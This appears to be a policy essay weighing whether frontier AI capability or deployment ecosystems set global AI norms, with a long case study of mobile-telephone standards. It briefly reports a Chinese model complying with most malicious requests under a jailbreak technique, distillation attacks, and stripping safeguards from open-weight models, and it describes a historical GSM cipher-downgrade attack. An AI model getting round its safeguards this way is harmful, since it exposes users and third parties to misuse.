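# Whether Frontier Capability or Deployment Ecosystems Decide Who Sets Global AI Norms

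## Two claims about who sets AI norms, and how to test them

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People in most other countries use or adapt these models. A safety practice must therefore spread to protect anyone beyond the company or country that began it. These practices include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse certain requests, and keeping a person in charge of decisions such as the use of a weapon.

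Officials, executives and scholars disagree about whether a country or company spreads its own practices by building the most capable models or by supplying the models, chips, cloud services and standards that the rest of the world builds on. A government that believes the capability claim has reason to keep its best chips from rivals, even if that means losing sales, while one that believes the deployment claim has reason to sell widely, because customers who cannot buy may settle on a competitor's technology for good.

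### What counts as a norm, and as success

A norm is a safety practice that others come to follow. It can be a software setting that is on by default, a company habit, a law, or a formal standard, which is a specification that members of a recognised standards body have agreed on. Many influential specifications never pass through such a body and prevail because most people already use them. Engineers call these de facto standards.

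Frontier capability means having the most capable AI models at a given time, as shown by benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and hands-on trials. A deployment ecosystem is the collection of products, platforms, cloud services, developer tools, standards and trained people through which a technology reaches users. The same company often leads in both, which is one reason the two claims are hard to tell apart.

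Success also needs a definition, because "the world follows our rules" can describe very different situations. In the weakest case, a government or company adopts a practice on paper by signing a declaration, publishing a policy or passing a statute. In a stronger case, people follow the practice in their work, whether or not a document requires it. The strongest case is enforcement, where somebody checks for breaches and can penalize them.

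An agreement between Washington and Beijing shows the gap between these degrees. Jake Sullivan (2026), President Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the administration secured China's agreement in 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot inspect either country's command systems, so the public evidence shows only that the two countries adopted this norm on paper.

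Even a law may not yet be enforceable. In *Allies and partners*, a June 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Scott and Pan (2026) noted that the provisions on high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply that August, while a separate EU proposal would delay the Act's implementation. Firms may prepare for provisions that have not taken effect, but regulators cannot yet enforce them. The degrees also need not come in order, since millions of people may follow a default setting that no policy mentions.

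### The capability claim

The fullest recent statement of the capability claim is *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It describes two possible states of US-China competition in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects AI that can transform economies and the balance of power. In the favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models trail by only a few months and authoritarian governments shape the norms.

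Anthropic argues that the political system in which people build the most advanced AI will shape how everyone develops and deploys it, and offers several ways a lead could have that effect. Most simply, if an American laboratory releases a much stronger model in 2028 and no Chinese laboratory can match it until 2029 or 2030, democratic governments have a year or two to write rules for abilities their rivals do not yet have. A comfortable lead would also relieve the pressure to move quickly. When rivals are evenly matched, companies on both sides feel pushed to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Finally, Anthropic expects countries to gravitate to the side with the better technology, the larger coalition to set global norms, and Washington to negotiate with Beijing over safety from a stronger position.

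To secure such a lead, Anthropic wants the United States to close the gaps in its export controls on advanced chips, which supply the computing power (compute) needed to train and run models. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It also wants action against what it calls distillation attacks, in which a laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts on a rival's model and uses its answers to reproduce the model's abilities.

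Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and the political stability of each country while its economy changes. It ranks intelligence first, partly because better models win more customers, but it says intelligence alone is "not sufficient" and asks Washington to promote exports of American AI. In its unfavourable scenario, Beijing gains influence through distribution, although Chinese models are somewhat weaker than American ones. Data centres from Huawei and Alibaba spread around the world, above all in poorer countries, and offer cheap models that customers can run on their own premises. Anthropic and the advocates of deployment therefore agree that adoption matters, but disagree about how far a lead in capability produces it.

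Anthropic has a commercial stake in this question because it sells frontier models and competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict. That does not make its argument wrong. A more serious problem is that the paper's claim that whoever has the best model will set the rules is a forecast, and its evidence about current safety practice fits that forecast poorly. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models.

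American laboratories were ahead during this period, but most of their closest rivals did not adopt their safety practices. Anthropic can answer that the lead was too small, because a laboratory a few months behind is still racing, and racing laboratories neglect safety. That answer is coherent, but it makes the claim harder to test, because the claim would then apply only to a lead well beyond the "at least several months" that Anthropic estimated for American models in May 2026.

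### The deployment claim

As President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks put a number on the rival claim at a Washington conference in June 2025. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he said the United States would have won if American technology accounted for "say, 80 percent of global compute" five years later. He wanted that technology "to become the standard" and welcomed the end of a Biden-era rule that would have restricted exports of advanced chips to much of the world. He also valued capability, as his strategy began with out-innovating the competition and he wanted a large American advantage over China in compute. Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers (Mitchell 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*).

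Sriram Krishnan, a White House senior adviser on AI, put it more briefly in an interview described in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*: "the metric is market share". He meant the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications together. He suggested that one way to measure it would be to count the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that each country's systems process. Axios noted that these would be hard to count, especially for Chinese systems.

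The White House says on its *AI Action Plan* web page that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". *America's AI Action Plan* itself calls for the adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware and standards throughout the world.

However, neither compute nor tokens measures norms. A data centre in a third country might buy American chips and run a Chinese open-weight model on them. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model, whereas a closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. By Sacks's measure, that data centre is an American success. But the model's refusals, blind spots and weaknesses come from its Chinese developer, or from whoever modified it last. Counting tokens by model would correct this error, but it wouldn't show whether anyone kept the developer's safeguards.

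Microsoft president Brad Smith set out the commercial reasoning in more detail in *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. He described an innovation race to invent the best technology and a diffusion race to put it to use most quickly and widely. He pictured AI as a stack, with data centres and chips at the bottom, models and developer services in the middle, and applications on top. Infrastructure lets people build models, models let people build applications, and customers who pay for applications finance more infrastructure.

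Smith then extended the argument to foreign markets, telling the senators that the contest between America and China for international influence would probably go to "the fastest first mover". He cited telecommunications equipment, where Western companies defined the international standards and Huawei, with help from Chinese state subsidies, later supplied the networks of many countries. He argued that a country that standardises on China's AI platform will probably keep relying on it. Microsoft, which was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, gains from this argument, and Smith used the same testimony to oppose numerical caps on chip shipments to countries such as India, Poland and Saudi Arabia. He did accept export controls that set security standards for the data centres receiving the chips.

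In practice, the camps disagree most sharply over selling chips to China itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the same Axios event that such sales defeat their own purpose, because they help Chinese companies improve the models that compete with American ones. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue away from Huawei and so slow the growth of a Chinese alternative. Amodei was predicting that market share would follow the quality of the models, and Krishnan that it would follow control of the hardware they run on.

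Sullivan holds a mixed position that is in some ways more complete. He wants to keep tight controls on the most advanced chips and calls any loosening a voluntary surrender of a decisive advantage. But he thinks building the most advanced model is not enough, and that the United States must also win "global buy-in" for its digital infrastructure. He compares this task to designing the system of trade, law and standards that Washington created after the Second World War, which lasted because other countries chose to join it. He calls standards "the grammar of global technology" and criticises the Trump administration for appearing to step away from the bodies that write them.

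Sullivan also describes a mechanism that market share does not measure. He argues that China exports bundles of telecoms hardware, cloud services, surveillance systems and payment platforms that favour state control and censorship by default, so a buyer who wants only a cheap network also gets those settings. This is the strongest form of the deployment claim so far, because it identifies how a product could carry a practice to people who never chose it. However, Sullivan asserts it in general terms, without showing how many buyers keep the defaults.

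### Diffusion as a source of national power

Much of the scholarly support for the deployment claim comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, drew interest from Microsoft and former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, among others, according to Good Authority's podcast note *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Sullivan cites Ding, and Smith's account of past industrial revolutions closely resembles Ding's.

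Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country becomes dominant by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, compares this theory to a sprint and Ding's alternative to a marathon. For Ding, the deciding factor is how thoroughly an economy uses a general-purpose technology. *Engines of Power* (2021), an article that applies Ding's theory to military strength, lists three features of such a technology: great scope for continual improvement, use throughout the economy, and a need for complementary inventions before its full value appears. Electricity is the standard example. Factories made their main productivity gains from it only after they had rebuilt their power systems so that individual electric motors drove the machines, which took a long time.

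What lets a country diffuse a technology faster than its rivals, Ding argues, is skill infrastructure, by which he means education and training that give a large number of ordinary engineers a working command of it. His historical cases compare countries that led in invention or in glamorous industries with countries that spread a technology widely:

- In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain gained most because it trained many mechanical engineers, partly through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and so spread mechanisation across its industries.
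- In the Second, Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead through machine tools and interchangeable parts, which reached a great many kinds of manufacturing.
- In the late twentieth century, Japan dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors. Computers nonetheless spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and the overtaking that leading-sector theory predicts never came.

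Ding also compared a larger group of countries statistically, relating their software engineering skills to their computer use. His theory favours the United States in AI, because he judges it better placed than China to train the necessary engineers.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book with his response. The reviewers accept much of his theory but dispute its use. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objected that the theory works only in retrospect, since nobody can say in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. He also called it "devoid of politics" because it offers leaders no choices or trade-offs and places the causes of a change in power decades before the change. David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to overtake a country with a much larger population,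 whatever it did with computers.

Ding replied to Kang that Japan's challenge was real, because its economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s. He told Drezner that researchers can estimate in advance how general a technology is, for example by counting the technical fields in which patents use its vocabulary. He left the difficulty of acting on his findings to policymakers.

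Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised the objection most relevant to norms. They asked whether reliance on foreign platforms, standards and ecosystems might hold a country back, and suggested that Ding's focus on domestic institutions undervalues the international setting. Ding's response concentrated on other points. Their question shows a limit to how far his theory supports the deployment claim. He set out to explain why one great power overtakes another in productivity, and therefore in economic power, rather than who sets rules. A country could grow rich by spreading AI through its hospitals and factories with foreign models, under foreign standards, without writing any rules that others follow. Smith needed a further argument to connect diffusion at home to influence abroad, and he used network effects.

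### When the better standard loses

A product has network effects when each user gains from the presence of other users. *Path Dependence*, an article on an economic history website, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains more from a gauge when more of the lines that connect to it use the same one.

Suppose two technical standards, A and B, compete for new users. Standard A has a quality of 10 and B has a quality of 8. Each also gives its users a network benefit equal to 5 times its share of all users. If B's share is *b*, then A's share is 1 − *b*, and a newcomer compares 10 + 5(1 − *b*) for A with 8 + 5*b* for B. B offers more only when its share is above 70 percent.

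| B's share of users | Value of A to a newcomer | Value of B to a newcomer | Newcomer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 9 | A |
| 50% | 12.5 | 10.5 | A |
| 70% | 11.5 | 11.5 | Either |
| 90% | 10.5 | 12.5 | B |

The same algebra gives a general rule:

threshold = 1/2 + quality gap / (2 × network benefit)

With a gap of 2 and a network benefit of 5, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70 percent. If B's quality falls to 4, the gap becomes 6 and the threshold rises to 110 percent, which no share can reach. Even if every existing user had chosen B, a newcomer would get 9 from B and 10 from A. Whenever the quality gap exceeds the network benefit, the better standard attracts every newcomer.

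The rule turns the dispute over AI into a comparison between how much models differ in quality and how much users gain, through shared tools, data formats and trained staff, from choosing what others choose. The capability claim is strongest where the quality gap is large and the gain from a common choice is small, and the deployment claim is strongest where the reverse is true. Both situations can exist at once in different markets. Anthropic observes that businesses were slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones, which suggests that the quality gap mattered to those buyers. A developer who needs to download and alter a model would weigh the options differently.

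Price changes the result too. If B's supplier offers each buyer a subsidy worth 3, B's effective quality rises from 8 to 11 and the threshold drops to 40 percent. Smith's account of Huawei follows this pattern. Existing users are also harder to move than newcomers. Without the subsidy, when B has 60 percent of users, a newcomer prefers A by 12 to 11, but a current user of B will stay if changing costs more than 1. Economists call this the switching cost, and they call the users and products already committed to a technology its installed base. Switching costs and an installed base can together keep an inferior standard in place for years after newcomers have begun to avoid it.

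The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the underlying theory in the 1980s. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but every adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers. At first buyers choose the technology they prefer, but chance soon gives one technology a lead. If a buyer's preference for A is worth 20 and each earlier adopter adds 2 to a technology's value, that buyer will choose B once B is more than 10 adopters ahead. From then on both kinds of buyer choose B, so its lead can only grow.

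Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that the winning technology need not be the better one, and that nobody can predict the winner from buyers' preferences and the technologies' properties alone. Once a technology has won, small changes in taxes or subsidies will not dislodge it. He added that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make the lock-in worse. He compared the process to an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers may begin on either side of the road, but once enough of them favour one side the rest follow, whether or not it is the better side.

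Timing matters greatly in this theory, which supports the capability claim more than its critics sometimes allow. Arthur showed that if all buyers share the same tastes, the first chooses the better technology, which makes it more attractive to the second, and the rival is never adopted. A lead in quality can therefore become a lead in deployment while few people have committed to a technology, but the same lead a few years later may achieve little. However, Arthur assumed that nobody owns or prices the technologies and that each buyer chooses once. In AI, companies set prices, governments subsidise them, and a developer can sometimes replace one model with another in an afternoon.

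For the question of norms, the larger omission in these models is safety rules, since they value a standard only by its quality and its other users. A buyer can adopt a product without adopting the rules. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, as Anthropic points out, so wide use of such a model may spread its abilities without its developer's restraint. Governments can also buy foreign technology while insisting on their own laws. According to Scott and Pan, the US administration promotes exports of American AI in order to place American expertise, values and norms at the centre of its allies' AI industries. Many of those allies want the products but resist depending on American suppliers. Some have laws that require data to stay within their borders, and European officials fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" to coerce them in a diplomatic dispute.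 In early 2026 a full break with American suppliers was still more a risk than a reality, but the resistance shows that selling AI to a country does not settle whose rules apply there.

Rules can also spread without products. A laboratory may copy a competitor's method of testing for dangerous abilities without ever using the competitor's model. A company's or country's market share is therefore a poor guide to its influence unless one can also explain how the practice spread.

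### Four routes, and the questions for each case

A safety practice can spread by imitation, when others copy a leader without being made to. They may admire the method, want to look equally responsible, or find copying cheaper than inventing their own. The capability claim relies on imitation when its proponents assume that rivals will look to the frontier for guidance. Imitation requires nothing from the leader but gives it no control, so others may copy only part of the practice or later drop it.

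Gatekeeping gives more control. A firm or state holds something that others need and grants access only to those who follow its rules. For example, Smith proposed security standards that foreign data centres would have to meet to receive advanced American chips. Gatekeeping is consistent with either claim, because a laboratory with the only model of its kind can impose conditions on its users, and so can a company whose app store every developer must use. This control weakens as soon as a good substitute appears.

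Inherited defaults spread a practice less visibly. A supplier builds a setting into a product, and everyone who builds on the product receives it, often without noticing. Sullivan describes Chinese digital infrastructure spreading practices this way, but defaults can spread protective settings as easily as repressive ones. The effect depends on wide deployment and on users leaving the setting alone. Defaults are harder to change in closed products than in open ones.

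The last route, market-access law, does not fit neatly into either claim. A government requires a practice of anyone who sells in its territory, and foreign companies comply to keep their customers there. The EU's AI Act works this way. A government can use this route without having the best models or the most popular platforms if its market is large enough to justify the cost of complying. Companies may not apply the practice in other countries, though, since they may prefer to make one version for the regulated market and another for the rest.

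Eight cases can be used to test the two claims. Three are earlier technologies, namely mobile telephone networks, smartphones and cloud computing. The five AI cases are companies' published safety frameworks, models with dangerous cyber skills, Chinese open-weight models, protocols that connect AI agents to other software, and the American and Chinese programmes to export AI. For each case, the questions are who led in capability, who led in deployment, whose safety practice spread and by what route, and whether others adopted it on paper, followed it or faced enforcement.

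A case where one country or company led in both capability and deployment can't settle much, because both claims predict the same winner. The informative cases are those where the leaders differ, or where a lead changed hands and we can check whether the source of the norm changed too. If a practice came from someone who led in neither, both claims fail for that case, and the explanation probably lies in law or the work of standards bodies. Timing also matters, because a company's dominance can't explain the spread of its practice if the practice spread first.

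The older cases have visible outcomes, whereas AI practices are recent and many exist only on paper. But the comparison needs care, because network effects differ in strength between technologies. A telephone cannot make a call unless it shares a standard with the local network, but two people can use different chatbots with little inconvenience. Adoption probably gave more power over the rules in telephony than it does in AI, at least until AI systems from different companies have to work together.

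## Mobile telephone networks: from GSM to 5G

Mobile telephony should fit the deployment claim best of the eight cases. Engineers have introduced a new generation of networks roughly every ten years since the early 1980s, from the analogue first generation (1G) to 5G, and each has given companies and governments another chance to write the rules.

Most of those rules concern radio signals and have little to do with safety, but they show what kind of lead persuades competitors to accept a proposal. The same committees also decide how phones encrypt calls, a safety practice that billions of people use without having chosen it.

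### How companies write a telecom standard

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, sets broad performance targets for each generation. It issued them for 3G in 1999, 4G in 2008 and 5G in 2015, according to *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024). The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a consortium that dates from 1998, writes the detailed specifications. It has seven regional or national standards bodies as partners and more than 850 companies and other organisations as members, according to *6G* (2024).

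Work on a new feature often begins with a study item, in which members examine whether an idea is feasible without promising to standardise it. Companies send written proposals, which 3GPP calls contributions, to a working group that handles one part of the system, such as the radio signal or security. According to Bruer and Brake's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), a proposal needs the support of four members before a group will take it up. Engineers from competing companies then revise the text until the chair judges that they agree.

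Formal votes are rare, and winning one takes 71 percent, according to remarks by Huang Ying, a vice president of the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, that appear in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. No company can reach that figure alone. The partner bodies publish the finished specifications as standards in their own regions. By the time 3GPP submitted its 5G work to the ITU, most participants regarded the ITU's approval as a formality.

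A company that gets its invention into a specification can earn money from every product built to that specification. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can build a compliant product without using the invention. 3GPP is not a legal entity, so members declare these patents to their regional bodies (IEEE ComSoc, *GreyB study*). The owners generally promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and leave the price to negotiation or the courts. LexisNexis (2026), which sells patent data, estimates that 5G licences are worth $15 billion a year.

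### GSM, CDMA and what each lead won

In the early 1980s Europe had nine competing analogue systems, and equipment from one country did not work in the next. In 1982 the association of European telephone administrations created the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design a common digital system, which took the group's initials, GSM.

Selian's *From 2G to 3G* (2001) describes how industrial rivalry nearly stopped the GSM project. France and Germany wanted a wide-band radio design that their manufacturers had invested in, while the Scandinavian countries wanted the narrow-band design that Ericsson and Nokia were developing. At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, France and Germany vetoed the narrow-band design after every other country had come to support it. They gave way later that year. In September operators from thirteen countries signed a commitment to introduce GSM by a common date, and a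 European directive reserved the same radio frequencies for it in every member state.

Commercial GSM service began in 1992. A few years later the American company Qualcomm introduced a rival that used code division multiple access (CDMA). GSM gives each caller a time slot on a radio channel, while CDMA lets many callers transmit on the same channel at once and separates them at the receiver by a code unique to each. Selian reported that CDMA could carry more than three times as much traffic as time-slot systems, and that the industry recognised it as the better radio technology.

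Most of the world chose GSM anyway. In 1999 it had 89 percent of mobile subscribers in Europe, 88 percent in Africa and 35 percent in the Asia-Pacific region, where CDMA had 14 percent. CDMA led GSM by 9 percent to 4 percent in North America, but most subscribers there still had analogue phones. Selian credits GSM's popularity to international roaming, which lets travellers use their own phones abroad. Roaming creates a network effect, as in the earlier example of two standards, because each country that joined made GSM more useful to people in the others.

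Regulation helped produce this result. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2001) explain in *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* that the European Community required GSM, while North American operators could choose among four digital standards. The European mandate therefore created a large group of GSM users before buyers could get Qualcomm's more capable radio technology, and by then much of the world had begun to commit to GSM.

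CDMA's technical quality mattered again when the industry designed 3G. 3GPP's founders agreed to combine new radio technology with an evolved version of the GSM core network, according to *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication*. Most GSM operators then installed wideband CDMA, a radio system that used the technique Qualcomm had championed. They kept their core networks, SIM cards and roaming agreements, and replaced GSM's radio system, which was weaker than CDMA's.

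*Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the single worldwide 3G design that European and Japanese leaders had hoped for failed to happen. Qualcomm promoted its own design, CDMA2000, and several American and Asian operators adopted it. The division lasted until 4G. In 2007 Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, chose LTE, the 4G standard from the GSM side, and Qualcomm abandoned its competing design the following year.

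Because GSM was widely adopted, later generations extended its backers' system, while Qualcomm's technical lead earned it money from phones that other companies built to that system. Bruer and Brake cite a 2017 report that Qualcomm could collect as much as $16.25 per handset, while Ericsson, which had helped create GSM, could collect $5.

### When China backed its own standards

In 2003 the Chinese government tried to use its market to establish its own security standard, WAPI, as an alternative to the encryption in Wi-Fi. It announced that wireless equipment would need WAPI to be sold in China. The encryption algorithm was secret, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only by working with a short list of Chinese companies. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China, the US government protested, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely. Two years later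 the members of the international standards body ISO rejected WAPI and chose the security standard that Wi-Fi manufacturers already used.

China did achieve part of its aim. Regulators later made WAPI a condition for selling phones with Wi-Fi, and foreign manufacturers, including Apple, added it. But the phones also supported ordinary Wi-Fi security, and most people kept using that.

The Chinese government backed TD-SCDMA, a 3G standard that the Chinese company Datang developed with Siemens. The ITU accepted it in 2000 as one of several 3G systems, but Beijing issued no 3G licences until 2009, partly to give domestic manufacturers time to produce equipment. It then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and the European and American systems to two smaller operators. China Mobile signed up well over 100 million 3G subscribers, yet almost no foreign operator adopted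 the standard. Japan's 2G system in the 1990s was similarly not used in any other country.

China's market was large enough to sustain a 3G standard that nobody abroad needed, but Chinese customers received 3G years after people in Japan and Europe. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) describes how China, after long promoting domestic alternatives to foreign standards, now encourages its companies to help write international ones. 5G was the first generation in which they did so from a position of strength.

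### Choosing the codes for 5G

A channel code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. 5G needed one code for its data channel, which carries content such as video and web pages, and another for its control channel, which carries short instructions about when and how a phone may transmit. Qualcomm favoured low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the 1960s. Huawei, China's largest maker of network equipment, favoured polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan had published less than a decade earlier.

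Polar codes turn a set of equally unreliable channels into some that are better and some that are worse. *Design of Polar Codes in 5G New Radio* (Bioglio, Condo and Land, 2018) explains that if a channel loses each bit with probability *d*, combining two uses of it produces one channel with a loss rate of (2 − *d*)*d* and another with a rate of *d*². When *d* is 50 percent, these rates are 75 and 25 percent. Repeating the step on both gives four channels with rates of about 94, 56, 44 and 6 percent. After many repetitions, nearly every channel is either almost useless or almost perfect, and the sender puts the message on the good ones.

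Polar codes worked best for short messages. *Parity-Check Polar Coding for 5G and Beyond* (2018) reports that they gained up to 1 decibel over their competitors for blocks of fewer than 1,000 bits, so a receiver could cope with a signal up to about a fifth weaker. Using them for large amounts of data looked riskier. AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a proposal that Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony also signed, warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes, which had no commercial implementations at the time.

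3GPP's radio working group debated the codes at three meetings in the second half of 2016. According to TechNode (2018), most Chinese manufacturers wanted to combine LDPC and polar codes for data, but Lenovo voted for LDPC alone, and LDPC won. In November the group chose polar codes for the control channel, with Lenovo's support. Bioglio and colleagues observe that the details of industry standards often come from a "quid pro quo" among companies. Polar codes do suit short messages, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the group chose them on merit or as a concession to Huawei.

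The choice also affected licensing income. ABI Research notes that the basic patents on LDPC had expired, while those on the newer polar codes were still in force. LDPC patents were also spread among many companies, with none dominant. Huawei had a commercial reason to promote polar codes, and its competitors had a commercial reason to prefer LDPC.

The votes became a national controversy in May 2018, when Chinese internet users learned that Lenovo had once supported Qualcomm's side. Huang replied that the debates were about technology and company interests, and that many other Chinese firms had voted the same way. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the later vote for polar codes by saying that Lenovo had considered China's industrial development, even though it had little technical experience with the codes. Liu's defence weakens Huang's because it presents at least one vote as a matter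 of national loyalty.

CircleID (2018) made a stronger claim, that nothing could pass in 3GPP if China strongly opposed it. It based this on deployment, arguing that the three big Chinese operators had more than a billion 4G subscribers between them and that equipment makers such as Ericsson and Nokia did not dare to oppose their largest customers. The 2016 decisions are compatible with a Chinese veto, but they show that buying power was not enough to get Huawei's preferred code adopted for the data channel.

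These choices will probably outlast 5G. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) takes LDPC and polar codes as the starting point for 6G. A company with a better idea must show that the benefits justify changing designs chip makers already understand.

### How much influence does Huawei have?

Analysts have measured Huawei's place in 5G by counting its proposals, patents and committee posts. Bruer and Brake used 2019 figures from IPlytics, a German patent-data firm, and Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Selected as the Company with the Most 5G Patents* reported later IPlytics results. Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia lead in 5G contributions* reported an assessment by the research firm Strategy Analytics. MLex (2026) described the latest LexisNexis ranking.

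| Measure | Leader | Others | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G contributions submitted, 2019 data | Huawei, 19,473 | Ericsson, 15,072 | Bruer and Brake |
| Approval rate of contributions, 2019 data | Ericsson, 34% | Nokia and Qualcomm, 33%; Huawei, 30% | Bruer and Brake |
| Approval ratio in 3GPP Releases 15 and 16 | Nokia | – | Fierce Network |
| Chairs of 3GPP groups | Ericsson | – | Fierce Network |
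| Share of valid 5G patents | Huawei, 15.93% | LG, 10.79%; Samsung, 10.55% | Asia Business Daily |
| Patent portfolio, weighted by citations and geographic reach | Qualcomm | Huawei, second | MLex |

Huawei ranks first in the counts of volume, but not in measures of how often others accepted its proposals, how much its patents matter, or who chairs the meetings. Some measures of acceptance put Ericsson first and others Nokia. The ranking also depends on whether analysts compare individual companies or regions. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Who is leading 5G development* grouped companies by region and put the European Union first in 2020. IEEE ComSoc's *USPTO* summarises a 2022 study by the US patent office, which found no notable gap between six leading companies, Huawei among them.

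The agreement among volume counts is weaker evidence than it looks. Buggenhagen and Blind (2022) found in *Development of 5G* that the numbers of publications, patents and contributions were highly correlated among companies that offered fair licensing terms, and suggested that large patent holders manage all three together. A company that files many patents will therefore tend to score well on contributions, regardless of their quality. MLex reports that China offsets the cost of taking part in standards work and pays rewards for technical contributions, which encourages companies to submit more.

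Chairing a group is useful because the chair decides when it has reached consensus. *Global Rivalry* found that Huawei had sent more people than any other organisation to three major standards bodies, including 3GPP, in recent years. Chinese participants as a whole made up a smaller share of working-group chairs than of attendees, although for Huawei, as for other large companies, the reverse was true. Bruer and Brake counted the officers in one of 3GPP's three main branches by the home region of their parent company. They found that since 2011 Chinese companies had held 11 chairs and 26 vice-chairs, while North American companies had held 5 chairs and 50 vice-chairs.

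These findings are more consistent with Huawei being a market leader than with it having captured 3GPP. Bruer and Brake compared Huawei's 22.9 percent score for approved 5G contributions with its 31 percent share of the equipment market. But these figures cannot be used to separate the effects of capability and deployment, since equipment sales pay for research and successful research helps to sell equipment. Huawei's prominence is also not unusual. Strategy Analytics found that 13 companies wrote more than 78 percent of the 5G papers, and PYMNTS (2024) reported that over 300 members of 3GPP had never submitted one.

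### How governments weakened GSM's encryption

Anyone with a suitable radio scanner could listen to many early analogue calls. GSM phones encrypted the radio link, and Selian counted this security among the system's most attractive features. Subscribers got this protection by default, because the network chose the encryption, and most never knew which version they had.

European governments argued over how strong GSM's encryption should be. Jan Arild Audestad, a Norwegian engineer who worked on the standard, told the newspaper *Aftenposten* in 2014 that the designers first proposed a 128-bit key, the secret number that scrambles a call. By his account, the British wanted only 48 bits, to make eavesdropping easier, while West Germany wanted strong encryption because East Germany could listen across the border. They compromised on 64 bits, of which ten were always zero. Each extra bit doubles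 the number of possible keys, so setting ten to zero made searching all the keys 1,024 times faster.

A5/1 was the stronger of GSM's two original ciphers. Because Western countries restricted exports of encryption, the designers also made a weaker version, A5/2, for use in some markets outside Western Europe. In 1999 the cryptographers Ian Goldberg, David Wagner and Lucky Green showed that an attacker could break A5/2 with about 65,000 steps of computation, which an ordinary computer could do almost instantly.

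A5/2, the export version of GSM's A5/1 cipher, also endangered people outside the markets that used it. Manufacturers built both ciphers into phones so that they would work wherever their owners travelled, and both ciphers used the same key. In 2003 Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller described how an attacker could pose as a base station, tell a phone to switch to A5/2, recover the key in less than a second, and then decrypt calls that A5/1 had protected. The attacker could pose as a base station because GSM phones did not check the network's identity. 3GPP prohibited A5/2 in new phones in 2007, almost two decades after its creation.

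3G introduced longer keys and required the phone and network to identify each other, but many phones can still fall back to 2G. Even in 5G, operators must support encryption of user data but may leave it off.

GSM's wide deployment gave hundreds of millions of people the same design, which protected their privacy better than analogue phones had but was still weak. Deployment does not explain the weakness, because governments set that limit before GSM had any customers, and later buyers had little say in it.

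### Why governments restricted Huawei

By 2021 Huawei had the largest share of the telecom equipment market and a leading 5G patent portfolio. It also wrote the most 5G security proposals, 385 in 2019 and 253 in 2020 by its own figures, which SESEC cites. Several governments still excluded it from their networks on security grounds.

A specification describes how equipment should behave, but it cannot guarantee that a supplier's software follows it or that the supplier cannot later be ordered to change that software. In 2012 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported suspected ties between Huawei and the Chinese military, which Huawei denied. Critics pointed to Chinese security laws that can oblige companies to assist the state. British inspectors reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering but did not attribute them to Chinese state interference.

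Australia barred suppliers that might be subject to a foreign government's directions from its 5G networks in 2018. The United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, and Sweden and Canada later announced bans on the company's 5G equipment. Britain decided in January 2020 to allow Huawei a limited role. That July, after Washington restricted the company's access to chips made with American technology, Britain told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Officials said they could no longer be confident in equipment that would have to use other chips.

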